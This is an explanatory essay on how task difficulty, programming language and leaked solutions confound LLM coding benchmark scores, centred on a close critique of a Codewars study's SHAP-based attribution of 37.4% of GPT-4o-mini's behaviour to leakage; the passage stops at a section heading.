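# Do coding benchmarks overstate the skill of language models? Task difficulty, language popularity and publication date as confounds

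## What does a coding score measure, and what can distort it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer programs as well as prose. They learn to do both by predicting text in a very large collection of documents, including much public source code. Researchers and developers compare the models' programming skill using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems that a computer can grade. The score is usually the percentage of problems a model solved, and people tend to read it as a measure of how well the model programs.

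Harder problems lower the percentage, and uncommon programming languages often do too. Problems that have been on the web for years can raise it, because the training data may have included the answers. The size of these effects is disputed, but it could be large. Barbero Jiménez (2024), in *An Evaluation of LLM Code Generation Capabilities Through Graded Exercises*, attributed more than a third of one model's performance to leaked solutions.

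### How the test works

For each test item, the model receives a problem statement, usually a few sentences of English plus the first line of the function to write, and returns a program. A grading script runs the program on inputs that the problem's author chose and compares the outputs with the correct ones. Programmers call these checks unit tests, and a program counts as a solution only if it passes all of them. Codewars, a site for practising on short exercises, runs each submission against a few visible tests and then a larger hidden set, so a program that just returns the expected answers to the visible tests fails.

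*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) did much to establish this way of grading. It introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Earlier studies had often scored a program by its resemblance to a reference solution. This works badly because very different programs can do the same job. Codex's incorrect programs often resembled the reference more closely than its correct ones did.

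The standard figure is pass@1, the share of problems for which a model's single attempt passes all the tests. It belongs to a family, pass@k, in which the model gets k attempts and one success is enough. Because a model can return a different program each time, Chen and colleagues drew n = 200 programs per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

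Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k picks are failures. For k = 1 the expression reduces to c/n, the success rate. The largest Codex model had a pass@1 of 28.8% but solved 70.2% of problems with 100 attempts at each, so two scores are comparable only if they use the same number of attempts.

A program can also pass a benchmark's tests without being correct. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, pass@1 fell by up to 19.3% because some programs that had passed the original tests gave wrong answers on the new inputs.

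### From a score to a claim

Codex's score of 28.8% measures how one model did on 164 problems, as judged by their tests. It supports the broader claim that Codex can program only to the extent that those problems represent the enormous number it wasn't given. Psychologists, who face the same problem with intelligence and personality tests, use the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports such a claim.

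Benchmark designers often don't check whether a score reflects the skill it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only about half of the benchmarks came with any evidence that they measured what they were supposed to, and only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. In 27%, the designers had chosen items at least partly because they were easy to obtain.

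*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two criteria from measurement theory for checking validity. Scores on two tests of the same skill should correlate across models, and they should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on an unrelated subject, such as geography trivia. These checks are useful, but they would miss some of the problems discussed here. Two coding benchmarks built from the same old web exercises could agree perfectly even if leaked solutions inflated the scores on both.

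Chance error and confounds can both distort a coding score. If the 164 HumanEval problems were a random sample, a score near 29% would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and adding problems would narrow it. Adding problems does not remove a confound, which is a factor that differs between the things compared and itself affects the score, so that its effect is mistaken for a difference in skill. If one model answers in Python and another in COBOL, ten thousand problems would measure the gap between their scores precisely but would not show how much of it comes from the language.

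### Leakage, memorization and the training cutoff

Contamination, or leakage, occurs when a model's training data contains a test problem, its solution or a close variant. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand to avoid it, because they had trained Codex on code from GitHub, the main public host of source code, where more than ten repositories already held solutions to problems from the competition site Codeforces. They then released HumanEval and its reference solutions on GitHub, so the precaution protected Codex but did little for later models.

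*Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a search tool for very large text collections, identifies four ways test items reach training data: the benchmark's makers took the items from the web, another benchmark or an online quiz reused them, a blog or paper quoted one as an example, or an item coincidentally matched something already online. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub projects, is an example of the first. In most of the contaminated entries the search found, the question and the correct answer appeared together.

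Contamination is a property of the training data, and it need not lead to memorization, in which a model reproduces a solution seen in training instead of working it out. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, tested two models with public training data, LLaMA and StarCoder. They compared items from that data with altered copies that were not in it. Scores did not rise when the training data held only the problem, only the solution, or both in separate places. When the problem and solution appeared together, scores for generated code rose by roughly 6% to 22%. These scores measured how closely the output resembled the reference code, which copying would improve, so the percentages do not translate into pass@1. The pattern still shows that finding a benchmark problem in a training set does not by itself prove that the score is too high.

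Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most leading models. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes the training data of Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as a proprietary mix of public online information, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data. Researchers therefore rely on the training cutoff, the date after which, according to the developer, little or nothing in the training data was published. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) used the cutoff as a natural experiment in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, since a model was probably trained on problems published before it and probably not on those published after.

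A model's training cutoff is an imprecise date. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two cutoffs for each model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the "reliable knowledge cutoff" is August 2025 and the "training data cutoff" is January 2026. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of what models know about dated events, put the effective cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B at September 2023, ten months before the declared one. *Dated Data* (2024) attributes such gaps to imperfect removal of duplicate documents and to the large amount of old material in new web crawls. The declared cutoff can also be too early. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. A problem published within a few months of the declared cutoff could therefore fall on either side of the actual one.

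### Difficulty, language and exposure

Task difficulty is how hard a problem is to solve without having seen it, and it affects the score directly. Difficulty varies widely even within HumanEval. The largest Codex model had a 90% chance per attempt of correctly writing code to add one to every number in a list, a 17% chance for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and a 0.5% chance for decoding text whose letters had been rotated in groups of three. Researchers can't observe difficulty itself, so they use a stand-in, such as a site's rating of the problem or the share of people who solve it.

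The programming language can affect a coding score because models have more code to learn from in some languages than in others. The complete version of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, an open collection for training code models, covers 224 million GitHub repositories and 770 languages, but Hugging Face warns that widely used ones such as C, JavaScript and Python are "heavily overrepresented". *UltraData-Code* (2026) describes a filtered selection from the same collection in which even well-known languages differ widely, with 70.6 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) for Java and 5.9 billion for Ruby. Rare languages can be left out of training altogether. According to *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), StarCoder's developers started from a collection in 358 languages and trained on the 86 that had more than 500 megabytes of code or ranked in the top 50 of a popularity index.

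A publication date cannot itself make a problem easier, so it matters mainly through task exposure, meaning how often a particular problem and its solutions appear online. An older problem has had more time to be copied. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews research finding that word-for-word reproduction increases by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the model's size or of the number of times a text occurs in the training data.

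Both languages and problems can be popular, but the two kinds of popularity affect a score differently. Abundant public Python code teaches a model syntax, libraries and habits that help with any Python problem, including new ones, so it improves the model's skill, if only in Python. Many copies of one exercise help with that exercise and perhaps its close variants. An exercise can be common online in Python but absent in COBOL, and a new Python problem has no exposure even though its language is popular. Roberts and colleagues measured exposure separately, by counting mentions of each problem's name or number on GitHub, and found that the count correlated with GPT-4's success only for problems from before the cutoff.

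These factors are hard to separate in practice. People solve easy problems more often and so post more solutions to them, so a high score on easy problems may reflect ease, exposure to posted solutions, or both. Older problems have been online longer, but they may also differ in difficulty. Barbero Jiménez found that human users of Codewars also do better on older exercises, perhaps because newer exercises are harder at the same official rating, or because people copy solutions. The site's hardest exercises are few and exist mainly in the most popular languages. A raw average by language would therefore include a larger share of hard problems for Python and hide part of its advantage, while the larger number of posted Python solutions would raise its score. Without measuring both effects, we cannot tell whether the average overstates or understates skill in Python.

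### Two invented models

A made-up example shows how much a confound can mislead. Suppose every problem is either easy or hard, and models A and B each take a 100-problem test with a different mix of the two.

| Model | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 80 easy, 20 hard | 76% |
| B | 95% | 30% | 20 easy, 80 hard | 43% |

Suppose model A takes a test with 80 easy problems and 20 hard ones, while model B takes a test with 20 easy problems and 80 hard ones. A solves 72 easy problems and 4 hard ones, for a score of 76%. B solves 19 easy problems and 24 hard ones, for a score of 43%. B solves a larger share of both kinds but scores 33 points lower because its test has more hard problems. At the same success rates, B would score 82% on A's test, and A would score 34% on B's.

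Both 76% and 43% are correct scores for their tests, but it is a mistake to conclude from them that A is the better programmer. The arithmetic would be the same if the problems were split into Python and COBOL, or old and new, instead of easy and hard. Here the mistake is easy to avoid because the table gives the success rates for each kind of problem. Published scores often lack that breakdown, and for leaked problems the developer may not know it either.

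### Two meanings of "overstates skill"

The claim that coding scores overstate skill can mean two things. One is that the score is inflated on the benchmark's own problems, because the model would have solved fewer of them if their solutions had not been in its training data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model can solve 50% of a benchmark's problems unaided, that 30% of the problems have leaked, and that it solves 90% of the leaked ones. Its score is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 90 = 62%, which is 12 points too high. A leak can add less to the score when the model could already solve most of the problems. A model that could solve 95% of them unaided would gain only 1.5 points from the same leak, even if it solved every leaked problem.

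"Overstate" can also mean that the score is accurate for the benchmark's problems but does not carry over to others. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model can legitimately score high on it and still make mistakes when the numbers get large. Similarly, a model may solve 90% of short Python exercises without any leakage and do much worse in Fortran or on harder problems.

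Prior exposure to the tasks and weak unit tests mostly inflate scores, while task difficulty and programming language mostly produce scores that don't carry over to other tasks. The two effects need different remedies. New problems address leaked solutions, but a new set of easy Python exercises still measures only skill at easy Python exercises. Including harder problems and less common languages helps scores carry over, but doesn't prevent inflation from leaked solutions if the problems are old.

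## What did the Codewars study find, and what do its percentages mean?

The claim that leaked solutions account for more than a third of a model's performance is based on one experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024. Barbero Jiménez chose it because it ranked second for programming on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and cost about a thirtieth as much as the full GPT-4o. Cost mattered because the experiment covered almost every Codewars exercise available in JavaScript, Python, C, R, Julia, Solidity, Fortran and COBOL. There were 14,346 in total, apparently counting an exercise once for each language it is available in.

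Bots downloaded each exercise, passed it to GPT-4o-mini and submitted the answer to Codewars. The model received the same description, solution template and visible tests that a human user sees. The prompt also asked for code that runs as fast as possible, since Codewars fails programs that exceed a time limit. Barbero Jiménez dropped 57 exercises, 0.4% of the total, because symbols in their solutions broke the submission software.

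### Ranks and points

Codewars ranks its exercises from kyu 8, the easiest, to kyu 1, the hardest. A kyu 8 exercise may be to check whether a number is even. One at kyu 2 or 1 may be to write a perfect Minesweeper player, or to compute, in under 128 characters of code, the area where two circles overlap. According to Codewars' *Reviewing a Kata*, the ranks come from the votes of users who solved the exercise during a trial period, so those who couldn't solve it have no say. Codewars' *Kata Reviewing Guidelines* call the handling of difficulty "far from perfect, and not balanced well". The ranks are still informative, because Barbero Jiménez found across about 8,000 exercises that the harder the rank, the smaller the share of people who finished an exercise after starting it.

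A plain percentage would treat the even-number exercise and the Minesweeper player as equals. Barbero Jiménez therefore gave GPT-4o-mini a weighted score in each language:

p = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + s₈r₈

Here r is the share of exercises at a given rank that the model solved in that language, and s is the number of points Codewars awards for solving one. Codewars' *Ranks* lists the awards: 2 points at kyu 8, then 3, 8, 21, 55, 149, 404 and 1,097 at kyu 1. Above kyu 7, each rank is worth roughly 2.7 times the one below it. A perfect score is 1,739, and kyu 1 accounts for 63% of it.

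### Results by rank, language and year

GPT-4o-mini beat the human completion rate at kyu 8 and 7 and roughly matched it at kyu 6 and 5 and on some kyu 4 exercises. It did much worse at kyu 3 and solved nothing at kyu 2 or 1. The comparison is loose because people chose which exercises to start, while the model had to attempt all of them. Models have also improved a lot since then. In *PerfArena* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 99% of hard problems from LeetCode, another practice site, across seven languages.

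GPT-4o-mini did better on easier exercises, but the study's abstract suggests the opposite to a reader who doesn't know the ranks. It says that success has a "positive correlation with the task difficulty". The correlation is with the kyu number, which is higher for easier exercises.

Python had the highest weighted score of the eight languages, at 36.1. Solving every exercise up to kyu 4 would have earned 87 points by Barbero Jiménez's count (the official awards add up to 89, so the count apparently leaves out kyu 8). Solving every exercise up to kyu 5 and nothing harder would have earned 34, close to the 36.1 the model got by solving most of the easy exercises and some of the harder ones. In Python and JavaScript, many of the model's failures on harder exercises were programs that ran too slowly, which suggests that its approach was often right. The model was fairly strong in C and R, and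 reliable mainly for basic tasks in Julia and Solidity. Its scores in Fortran and COBOL were far lower. Much of the COBOL code had syntax errors, which were extremely rare in the other languages.

Overall, the scores rose with the amount of code that programmers had uploaded to GitHub in each language. The ranking of the languages is not very reliable, though, because the rarer ones have so few hard exercises. GPT-4o-mini failed all six of the kyu 3 exercises in C and the only one in R. If it had solved the one in R, R's score would have risen by 149 points, to more than four times Python's.

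Both GPT-4o-mini and people also scored higher on exercises published in the site's early years than on recent ones, but the model's decline was steeper. Both declines remained when Barbero Jiménez left out the hardest ranks. On the remaining basic and intermediate exercises, the model outscored people on the oldest but scored below them on the newest.

Barbero Jiménez suggests two possible causes for both declines. Newer exercises may be harder than older ones at the same rank (difficulty drift), and solutions may have spread online. A GitHub search for "codewars" found about 38,500 public repositories with solutions, so copying was possible. But Barbero Jiménez writes that the trend by year does not favour either explanation. The 37.4% figure comes from a separate analysis.

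### How the study arrived at 37.4%

Barbero Jiménez trained a surrogate, a much simpler model that predicts whether GPT-4o-mini will solve an exercise, because no one outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4o-mini to see why it solved one. The surrogate makes its predictions without using the exercise's text. It uses only facts about the exercise and the programming language, which the study sorts into three groups.

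| Group | Facts the surrogate uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Rank; share of users who finished the exercise, in any language and in the language of the attempt | 46.6% |
| Leakage | Days since publication; number of users who finished the exercise, in any language and in the language of the attempt | 37.4% |
| Language | The language itself; code uploads to GitHub in that language; its position in GitHub's ranking | 16% |

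The surrogate is a linear support vector machine. It multiplies each fact, or feature, by a coefficient, adds the products and predicts success if the total is above zero. In cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from its training, it correctly predicted GPT-4o-mini's result 74.88% of the time. A more complex method that combines many decision trees reached 74.91%, so Barbero Jiménez kept the simpler one.

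The next step was to divide each prediction among the features with SHAP, a widely used method for explaining predictions. It adapts the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The players here are the features, and the winnings are the gap between the prediction for one task and the average prediction. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how far the expected prediction moves at each step, and averages the movements over every possible order. For a linear model with independent features, the documentation of SHAP gives a short formula for the result:

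φ = β(x − μ)

where φ is the SHAP value of a feature for one task, β is the feature's coefficient, x is its value for that task and μ is its mean over all the tasks. A feature gets a large value if it has a large coefficient and the task is unusual in that respect. The SHAP values of a task add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.

Finally, Barbero Jiménez removed the minus signs, added up each feature's values across the data, and scaled the totals to sum to 100%. The scaled totals within each group added up to 46.6%, 37.4% and 16%.

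### A small example

In an invented example, a surrogate has two features, the share of users who finished an exercise and the number who finished it. The share has a coefficient of 3. The number has a coefficient of 0.5 and is on a logarithmic scale, so 100 counts as 2, 1,000 as 3 and 10,000 as 4. Across three exercises, the mean share is 60% and the mean on the logarithmic scale is 3.

| Exercise | Share who finished | Number who finished | SHAP value of share | SHAP value of number |
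|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10,000 | 3 × (0.8 − 0.6) = +0.6 | 0.5 × (4 − 3) = +0.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 100 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 40% | 1,000 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 0 | 0 |
| Sum without signs | | | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Ignoring signs, the share of finishers accounts for 1.2 of the 2.2 points, or 55%, and the number of finishers accounts for the other 45%. If the number of finishers is used as a proxy for leakage, as it is in the study, the "leakage share" of this surrogate is 45%.

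SHAP values describe how the predictions differ from one exercise to another. Each column of them adds up to zero, because the distances of a set of numbers from their mean always cancel out, so the values don't show how many exercises the model solved. The 45% figure therefore does not mean that 45% of the successes came from leaks.

A linear model also adds a constant to every prediction. With a constant of −2, this surrogate predicts success on all three exercises. With −3 it predicts one success, and with −5 it predicts none. The SHAP values are the same in each case, so the leakage share stays at 45% even when the surrogate predicts no successes.

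Conversely, suppose that all the exercises had leaked equally, with the same publication date and number of finishers, and that GPT-4o-mini had copied every answer. The leakage features would not vary, so their SHAP values would be zero and the leakage share would be 0%. If instead the exercises differed only in age, age would have a 100% share even if it hardly affected the predictions.

So 37.4% is the share of the variation in the surrogate's predictions that this method assigns to publication date and completion counts. The study describes it more loosely. In one place it attributes 37.4% of the "model behavior" to features related to leakage, and in the conclusions it says that leakage seems to account for up to 37.4% of the performance. Performance ordinarily means the share or weighted score of the exercises solved, which this analysis does not divide up. The analysis also does not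 show how far the score would drop if every leaked solution were removed from the training data.

### Does allowing for correlated features change this?

The short formula assumes that the features are independent, but these aren't. People finish easy exercises more often, and popular languages have more users to finish them. Barbero Jiménez therefore used a different version of SHAP, which allows for correlations and estimates the values from 100,000 samples.

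This version differs in how it treats features it has not yet revealed. The short formula sets them to their averages. The correlation-aware version sets them to what one would expect given the features already revealed, so knowing that an exercise is kyu 8 raises the expected number of people who finished it. A feature's value then depends on the other features too. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* derives the formula, in which the weights on the features and the weights on their means turn out to be equal and opposite. One can therefore write it as

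φ = βT(x − μ)

where x, μ and β now cover all the features at once and T is a table of weights that depends on the correlations. The distances from the mean still cancel out over the data, and the constant still has no effect. The objection in the last section therefore applies to the version that the study used.

The correlations do change how SHAP divides the credit among the features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) uses a model that adds x₁, twice x₂ and three times x₃. If each feature is one unit above its mean and all are independent, their SHAP values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the values become 1, 2.4 and 2.6. The total is still 6, but 0.4 of the credit has moved from x₃ to x₂.

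A feature can get credit even when the model doesn't use it. In another test, Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, but the correlation-aware version still gave body mass index some credit because it is related to the features the model did use.

This could matter a good deal for the Codewars analysis. Suppose a surrogate predicts success from ease alone, and that ease and the number of finishers are jointly normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.6. If SHAP reveals the number of finishers before ease, the expected prediction moves by 0.6 times that number. If it reveals ease first, the number of finishers adds nothing. The average of the two orders is 0.3 times the number. Over many exercises, the number of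 finishers would receive about 26% of the total credit, even though its coefficient is zero. The study's grouping would count that 26% as leakage.

The correlation-aware version can still be appropriate. Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the question. To predict how a bank's model would respond if a loan applicant changed something, one should credit only the features that the model uses. Sharing credit among correlated features can work better for learning about the world behind the data. In their simulation of 1,000 genes, of which 40 affected the response to a drug, the correlation-aware values picked out more of the 40. Barbero Jiménez also wanted to learn about something outside the surrogate, so the choice is defensible. But sharing credit suits a search for candidates worth investigating, whereas the Codewars study needed to separate two correlated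 causes, ease and leakage, and this version of SHAP mixes their credit by design. It also assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution, which cannot be true of the yes-or-no features that mark the programming language.

Removing the minus signs causes a smaller problem. If one leakage feature raises a prediction by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.4, their combined effect is 0.1, but the study's method would count 0.9. Some of the 37.4% could therefore come from effects within the same group that offset each other.

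### Do the leakage features measure leakage?

None of the features records whether a solution was in GPT-4o-mini's training data. The study uses the number of people who finished an exercise as a proxy, reasonably assuming that more finishers means more people who might post a solution. But an exercise can also have many finishers because it is easy or clearly described, and either would help a model that had never seen the solution.

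Barbero Jiménez included both the number and the share of users who finished each exercise, partly to separate difficulty within a rank from leakage. The share was meant to capture that difficulty, leaving the number to capture leakage. But the share is an imperfect measure of difficulty because it covers only people who decided to start. An exercise that looks hard may attract a few experts, most of whom finish it. Its high share would make it seem easy, and the analysis would attribute the difficulty reflected in its low number of finishers to leakage.

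In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues show how this kind of error arises. They simulated a company whose customers were more likely to renew a subscription if they had reported more bugs, although reporting bugs had no effect on renewal. Customers who needed the product used it more, ran into more bugs and renewed anyway, but their need was not in the data, so SHAP attributed the renewals to bug reports. On Codewars, an effect of how easy an exercise is could likewise be attributed to how many people have completed it.

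The 37.4% could also be too low, and the study contains an argument for this. The paper that introduced APPS, an earlier coding benchmark, had suggested that models do more than memorize, because a model that only memorized would do equally well on easy and hard problems. Barbero Jiménez replies that more people solve the easy ones, so more solutions leak, often in several variants. If so, rank and completion rates partly measure leakage, and some of the 46.6% should be attributed to leakage. Barbero Jiménez acknowledges that no feature belongs to one group alone. Since the attribution could be wrong in either direction, 37.4% is not an upper limit, despite the "up to" in the conclusions.

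Publication date depends less on how easy a task is than completion counts do, but it influenced the surrogate less than rank and the completion figures did. It is also the feature that can be checked against the human results. People do not learn from GitHub the way models do, yet their scores were also lower on newer tasks. Whether copying or difficulty drift explains this, at least part of the model's decline could have a cause other than its training data.

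GPT-4o-mini's success rate declined more steeply than people's did. This extra decline seems to be better evidence of leakage than the overall decline, but the results by rank suggest that harder exercises could also explain it. GPT-4o-mini beat people on the easiest exercises but solved none of the hardest, so its success depended more on difficulty than theirs did. If new exercises had become somewhat harder without a change of rank, the model's success rate would have fallen more than people's even without leakage.

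### How much does the surrogate explain?

How good the surrogate's 74.88% accuracy is depends on how often GPT-4o-mini succeeded. If GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the tasks, always guessing "solved" would be right 60% of the time, and the surrogate would be about 15 points better. If GPT-4o-mini solved 70%, the surrogate would be less than five points better. The study does not report this comparison.

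The surrogate gets about one prediction in four wrong. The three shares still add up to 100% because the last step of the calculation scales them to do so, and they would add up to 100% even if the surrogate predicted no better than chance. The calculation gives no separate share to whatever made GPT-4o-mini succeed or fail on the tasks that the surrogate got wrong. The more complex method did no better, which suggests that the problem lies in the features. They leave out most of what makes one exercise different from another.

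Barbero Jiménez acknowledges that the surrogate's errors add noise to the percentages and calls for more precise methods and more meaningful features. The paper also lists limitations of the experiment as a whole. Short exercises cover only a small part of a developer's work, which also includes finding bugs, writing documentation and planning changes across a large program. Unlike in everyday use, GPT-4o-mini had no chance to correct its code after a person pointed out a mistake.

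The study is also hard to check. Codewars prohibits using AI to solve its exercises automatically, so Barbero Jiménez created accounts for the experiment and deleted them afterwards. To avoid helping cheats, he
 released neither the bots' code nor the model's solutions. Other researchers would have to repeat the whole collection to find out, for instance, how the 37.4% would change if completion counts were moved to the difficulty group. No replication or published reply seems to have appeared. *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation* (Zhang and Kothari, 2025) cites the study only in passing, for the general point that models still produce faulty or insecure code.

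### The comparison the study left out

Barbero Jiménez proposes testing each new model only on problems published after its training cutoff. Benchmark developers could keep their benchmarks current by adding new GitHub repositories or newly published exercises. Evaluators would then not need a proxy for leakage, such as completion counts.

The study's data would have allowed a first attempt at separating the effects of leakage and rising difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-4o mini* page gives a knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023, and the Codewars exercises ran into 2024. Barbero Jiménez plotted the scores by year but did not compare exercises from before and after the cutoff. Leakage should make scores drop around that date, whereas a gradual rise in difficulty should make them decline gradually before and after it. The comparison would have included few exercises from after the cutoff, with none at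 kyu 1, and would have needed a check that these were no harder than those from just before.

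## How much does a score depend on how hard the problems are?

GPT-4o-mini solved most of the easiest Codewars exercises and none of the hardest, and newer models also solve far fewer hard competition problems than easy ones. In *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?*, Jha and Jha (2026) tested two models on 315 Codeforces problems, 105 at each of three difficulty levels. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 91.4% of the easy problems, 70.5% of the medium ones and 28.6% of the hard ones. The older GPT-4o solved 61.9%, 39.0% and 9.5%.

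With these rates, testing the two models on different mixes of problems could reverse their order, as it did for the invented models A and B. Claude would score 39% on a test with 80% hard problems and 10% from each of the other tiers, while GPT-4o would score 54% on a test with 80% easy problems.

The exact figures are less reliable than the decline. A program had to pass at most three public tests, so some wrong programs probably counted as correct. The limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have lowered scores, since the models had to write a plan and a proof before the code. Claude's syntax errors rose from 9 to 31 when the prompt asked for the proof. Jha and Jha blame formatting mistakes, but some answers may have reached the token limit before the code was complete. The limit can't explain much of GPT-4o's decline, because only six of its programs had syntax errors. All the problems predate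 both models' training cutoffs, so leaked solutions could have raised the scores in any tier.

*PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) tested six smaller or older models in five languages and found that they also did much worse on harder problems.

### Ways to measure difficulty

Jha and Jha used Codeforces ratings to sort the problems. Other researchers use other stand-ins for difficulty, and each leaves something out.

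| Measure | Where it comes from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site label, such as easy, medium or hard on LeetCode | Staff or users of the site | Differences between problems with the same label |
| Contest rating | Results of contestants who have ratings themselves | How hard the problem is with more time, or for someone who knows the technique |
| Human completion rate | Share of people or submissions that succeed | People who saw the problem and didn't try |
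| Human working time | Timings or estimates from programmers | The difference between long, routine work and a short but tricky problem |
| Complexity of the reference solution | Its length, branches, loops and so on | How hard it is to understand the problem or find the idea |
| Failure rate of models | Results of a particular set of models | Whether failures come from difficulty or faulty tests, and successes from skill or leaked solutions |

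Difficulty labels and tiers can be very broad. Jha and Jha's hard tier covers ratings from 1,901 to 3,500, so Claude's score of 28.6% depends heavily on which problems in that range the sample included. The kyu ranks on Codewars have the same weakness.

### Item response theory

People who design exams have a similar problem, because a student's mark depends on both the student and the questions. Item response theory estimates the two together from a record of who answered what correctly. In a common version, the chance that a model solves a problem is

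P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and a model has a 50% chance on a problem whose difficulty equals its ability.

A model with an ability of 1 has a chance of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, of solving a problem with difficulty b = 0 and discrimination a = 1. If b = 2 instead, its chance falls to 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. Higher discrimination can widen the gap between models. On a problem with b = 0, models with abilities of −1 and 1 have chances of 27% and 73% if a = 1, but 12% and 88% if a = 2. The Rasch model is a simpler version that gives every problem the same discrimination.

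Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. It can put two models on one scale even if they were given different tests, as long as enough problems or other models link the tests. But it cannot distinguish an easy problem from a leaked one. If most models have seen the answer to a hard problem, they will solve it and its estimated difficulty, b, will be low. The estimate therefore describes how hard the problem was for those models, not how hard it would be for a model that had never seen it.

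### One task, many prompts

The wording of a problem also affects how hard it is. In *TaskEval*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the task from its wording by giving models 18 prompts for each task. GPT-4 wrote the prompts at three levels of detail, with six phrasings of each. The tasks were the problems of HumanEval+, which adds tests to HumanEval, and 200 methods from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes. GPT-3.5 and four small open models each wrote five programs per prompt, or 90 per task. Tambon and colleagues then estimated difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, using a version of item response theory that accepts the share of programs that passed instead of a single pass or fail.

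All five models succeeded at generating a database query with the benchmark's original prompt, which included an example that practically gave away the answer. The new prompts did not include the example, so the task's estimated difficulty was 0.75. Another task was to check that a list is in ascending order and that no number has "more than 1 duplicate". All five models failed with that wording. They did much better with other prompts, such as one that ruled out any number appearing "more than twice", and the task's estimated difficulty was only 0.17.

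The tasks that best separated the models mostly had difficulties between 0.2 and 0.4. On much easier or harder tasks, the models tended to succeed or fail together. A few tasks had negative discrimination, which means that weaker models did better on them than stronger ones. Tambon and colleagues checked 12 such tasks that most models had failed, and found faulty descriptions in eight. In one, the models had to write a cosine function using a helper function whose code they couldn't see. The helper already converted degrees to radians, so models that sensibly did the conversion themselves got the wrong answer. With only five models, though, one model's quirk can make a task's discrimination negative.

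### Where people and models disagree

Tambon and colleagues also asked paid developers to estimate how long 120 of the tasks would take. They had planned to have people solve the tasks, but several of the ten developers in a pilot used language models despite a ban. Agreement between the estimates and the tasks' difficulty for models was low, at 0.21 for HumanEval+ and 0.14 for ClassEval, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

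Writing XML files and converting numbers to hexadecimal were very easy for the models, although developers expected both to take a while. The models did worse on tasks that combined several conditions. One such task was to replace the spaces in a text with underscores, but any run of more than two spaces with a single dash. The developers' median estimate for it was five minutes, but its difficulty for the models was 0.96, close to the maximum, because their programs kept mixing up the two rules.

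The low agreement may partly reflect poor guesses by people who never attempted the tasks. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) also found low agreement, although none of its six main datasets was about coding. The study used results from thousands of models to estimate the difficulty of each question, then compared these estimates with human measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak or close to zero. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty in one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 in another.

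Human measures of difficulty seem to work better when the problems vary widely. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which difficulty for models rose steadily with the logarithm of the time people needed. It also reports pooled results for 66 models on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of contest problems with human difficulty labels. The models solved 83% of the easy problems, 45% of the medium ones and 18% of the hard ones. HumanEval tasks are all short, so there is much less variation in difficulty for human estimates to capture. Human labels can therefore be good enough for comparing large groups of problems but still predict poorly how hard a single problem is for a model.

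A score also depends on the type of problem. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) rated six models on the Codeforces scale separately for each type, and the models' ratings varied more by type than people's did. The models did better on problems that call for known techniques, such as standard data structures, than on those that depend on spotting something specific to the problem. Two problems with the same contest rating can therefore differ in difficulty for a model.

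This may be less true of newer models. In Jha and Jha's test, which had the same mix of difficulty for each problem type, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved between 60% and 69% of the problems of each type, including 64% of the "greedy" problems, one of the types the earlier models did poorly on. But with only 45 problems of each type, the test could easily miss a moderate weakness.

*AdaptiveLLM* (2025) suggests that the length of a model's reasoning before it answers may be a better guide to how models perform than human success rates on LeetCode or ratings on Codeforces.

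### The tasks that every model failed

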